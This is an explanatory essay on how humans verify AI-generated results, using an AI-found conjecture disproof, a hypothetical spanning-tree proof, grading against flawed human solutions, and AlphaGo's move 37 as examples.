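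Counterexamples are usually easy to check. Anyone can refute the claim that all odd numbers above 1 are prime by pointing to 9. But according to an AI estimate that Huiberts quotes, the smallest shape in this disproof has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Writing out that number at one digit per second would take about 300 billion years. Nobody can examine the shape and count the steps between its corners, so people can check the claim only by checking the proof.

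The conjecture matters for the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems such as scheduling flights, because the textbook version moves from corner to corner of a shape. If some shapes require extremely long paths, this version can't always be fast. Huiberts did judge the result's practical relevance, and considers it limited because real programs slightly alter the problem to avoid such trouble, and earlier research had shown that one version of this trick is always reasonably fast.

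Other experts are trying to understand the proof. Kalai learned of the result in an email from the mathematician Jesús De Loera, which started an exchange among experts. De Loera is planning an online seminar to study the new work, which could reveal ideas that help with other problems in a way that checking the proof by computer can't.

### Simplifying a proof by hand

Researchers can also check an AI's proof by working through it themselves. For example, a model might propose a new method for finding the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, and argue that it always works and is fast. Three computer scientists could then verify the argument and publish a simpler version.

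These three would have to follow the steps, unlike the experts who relied on Lean to check the Hirsch proof. Simplifying an argument is also a harder test than approving it, because someone has to know what a step contributes to remove it safely. A reader who had only skimmed the argument could correctly approve it by luck but would have trouble shortening it.

Only a proof could show that the method always works and stays fast on every network. Even a thousand correct answers would not, though Brandon Dixon, Monika Rauch and Robert Tarjan could verify any single answer quickly. In 1992, they showed how to check in linear time whether a proposed tree is the cheapest, which means that doubling the size of the network only doubles the work.

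### When the human solution is wrong

People who can do a task may still reject correct work if they compare only the results and trust their own. For example, physicists who grade an AI model's calculations against human solutions will mark a right answer wrong whenever the human result is wrong.

This problem gets worse as AI improves. Suppose the human solution is wrong 6% of the time and the model's is wrong 2% of the time, independently. When they disagree, the human solution will be wrong and the model's right about three-quarters of the time, so a marker who always sides with the human solution will usually be mistaken.

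Comparing the steps can settle a disagreement between two calculations of the same quantity. Their intermediate steps may differ for good reasons, but if both use the same method, someone can find the first line where they differ and check only that line.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul at Go, a game in which two players place stones on a board to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players had learned to avoid such moves so early because they let the opponent take a lot of territory along the edge.

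Michael Redmond, an English-language commentator with the highest professional rank, called the move very strange, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, estimated the chance that a human would play it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and the move became famous as a brilliant one.

The win alone doesn't justify this change of mind, because commentators can judge moves by who won in Go as well as in chess. A better test would be to have a stronger program compare the positions after move 37 and after the alternatives.

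Two games later, AlphaGo itself misjudged a position and replied badly to Lee's unexpected 78th move. Demis Hassabis, who led the company that built AlphaGo, said that the mistake came on move 79, but that the program's own estimate showed it winning until around move 87. Later analysis suggested that the best reply would have defeated Lee's move, so its success depended on AlphaGo missing that reply.

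A step in a proof is easier to judge than a move in Go because it comes with its justification. The third line of the proof about odd numbers follows from the second, regardless of the lines after it. Nobody could give such a justification for move 37. AlphaGo chose it after trying many continuations and estimating how good the resulting positions were, and a commentator would have had to do something similar to confirm the choice.

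But this advantage of proofs applies only to validity. Move 37 was obviously legal, and Redmond and the other commentators had to judge whether it would help while the game was still going on. The mathematicians had the finished Hirsch disproof, but someone who saw only its first ten pages would face the same difficulty as the commentators. They might confirm every line and still not know whether the argument would reach its conclusion.
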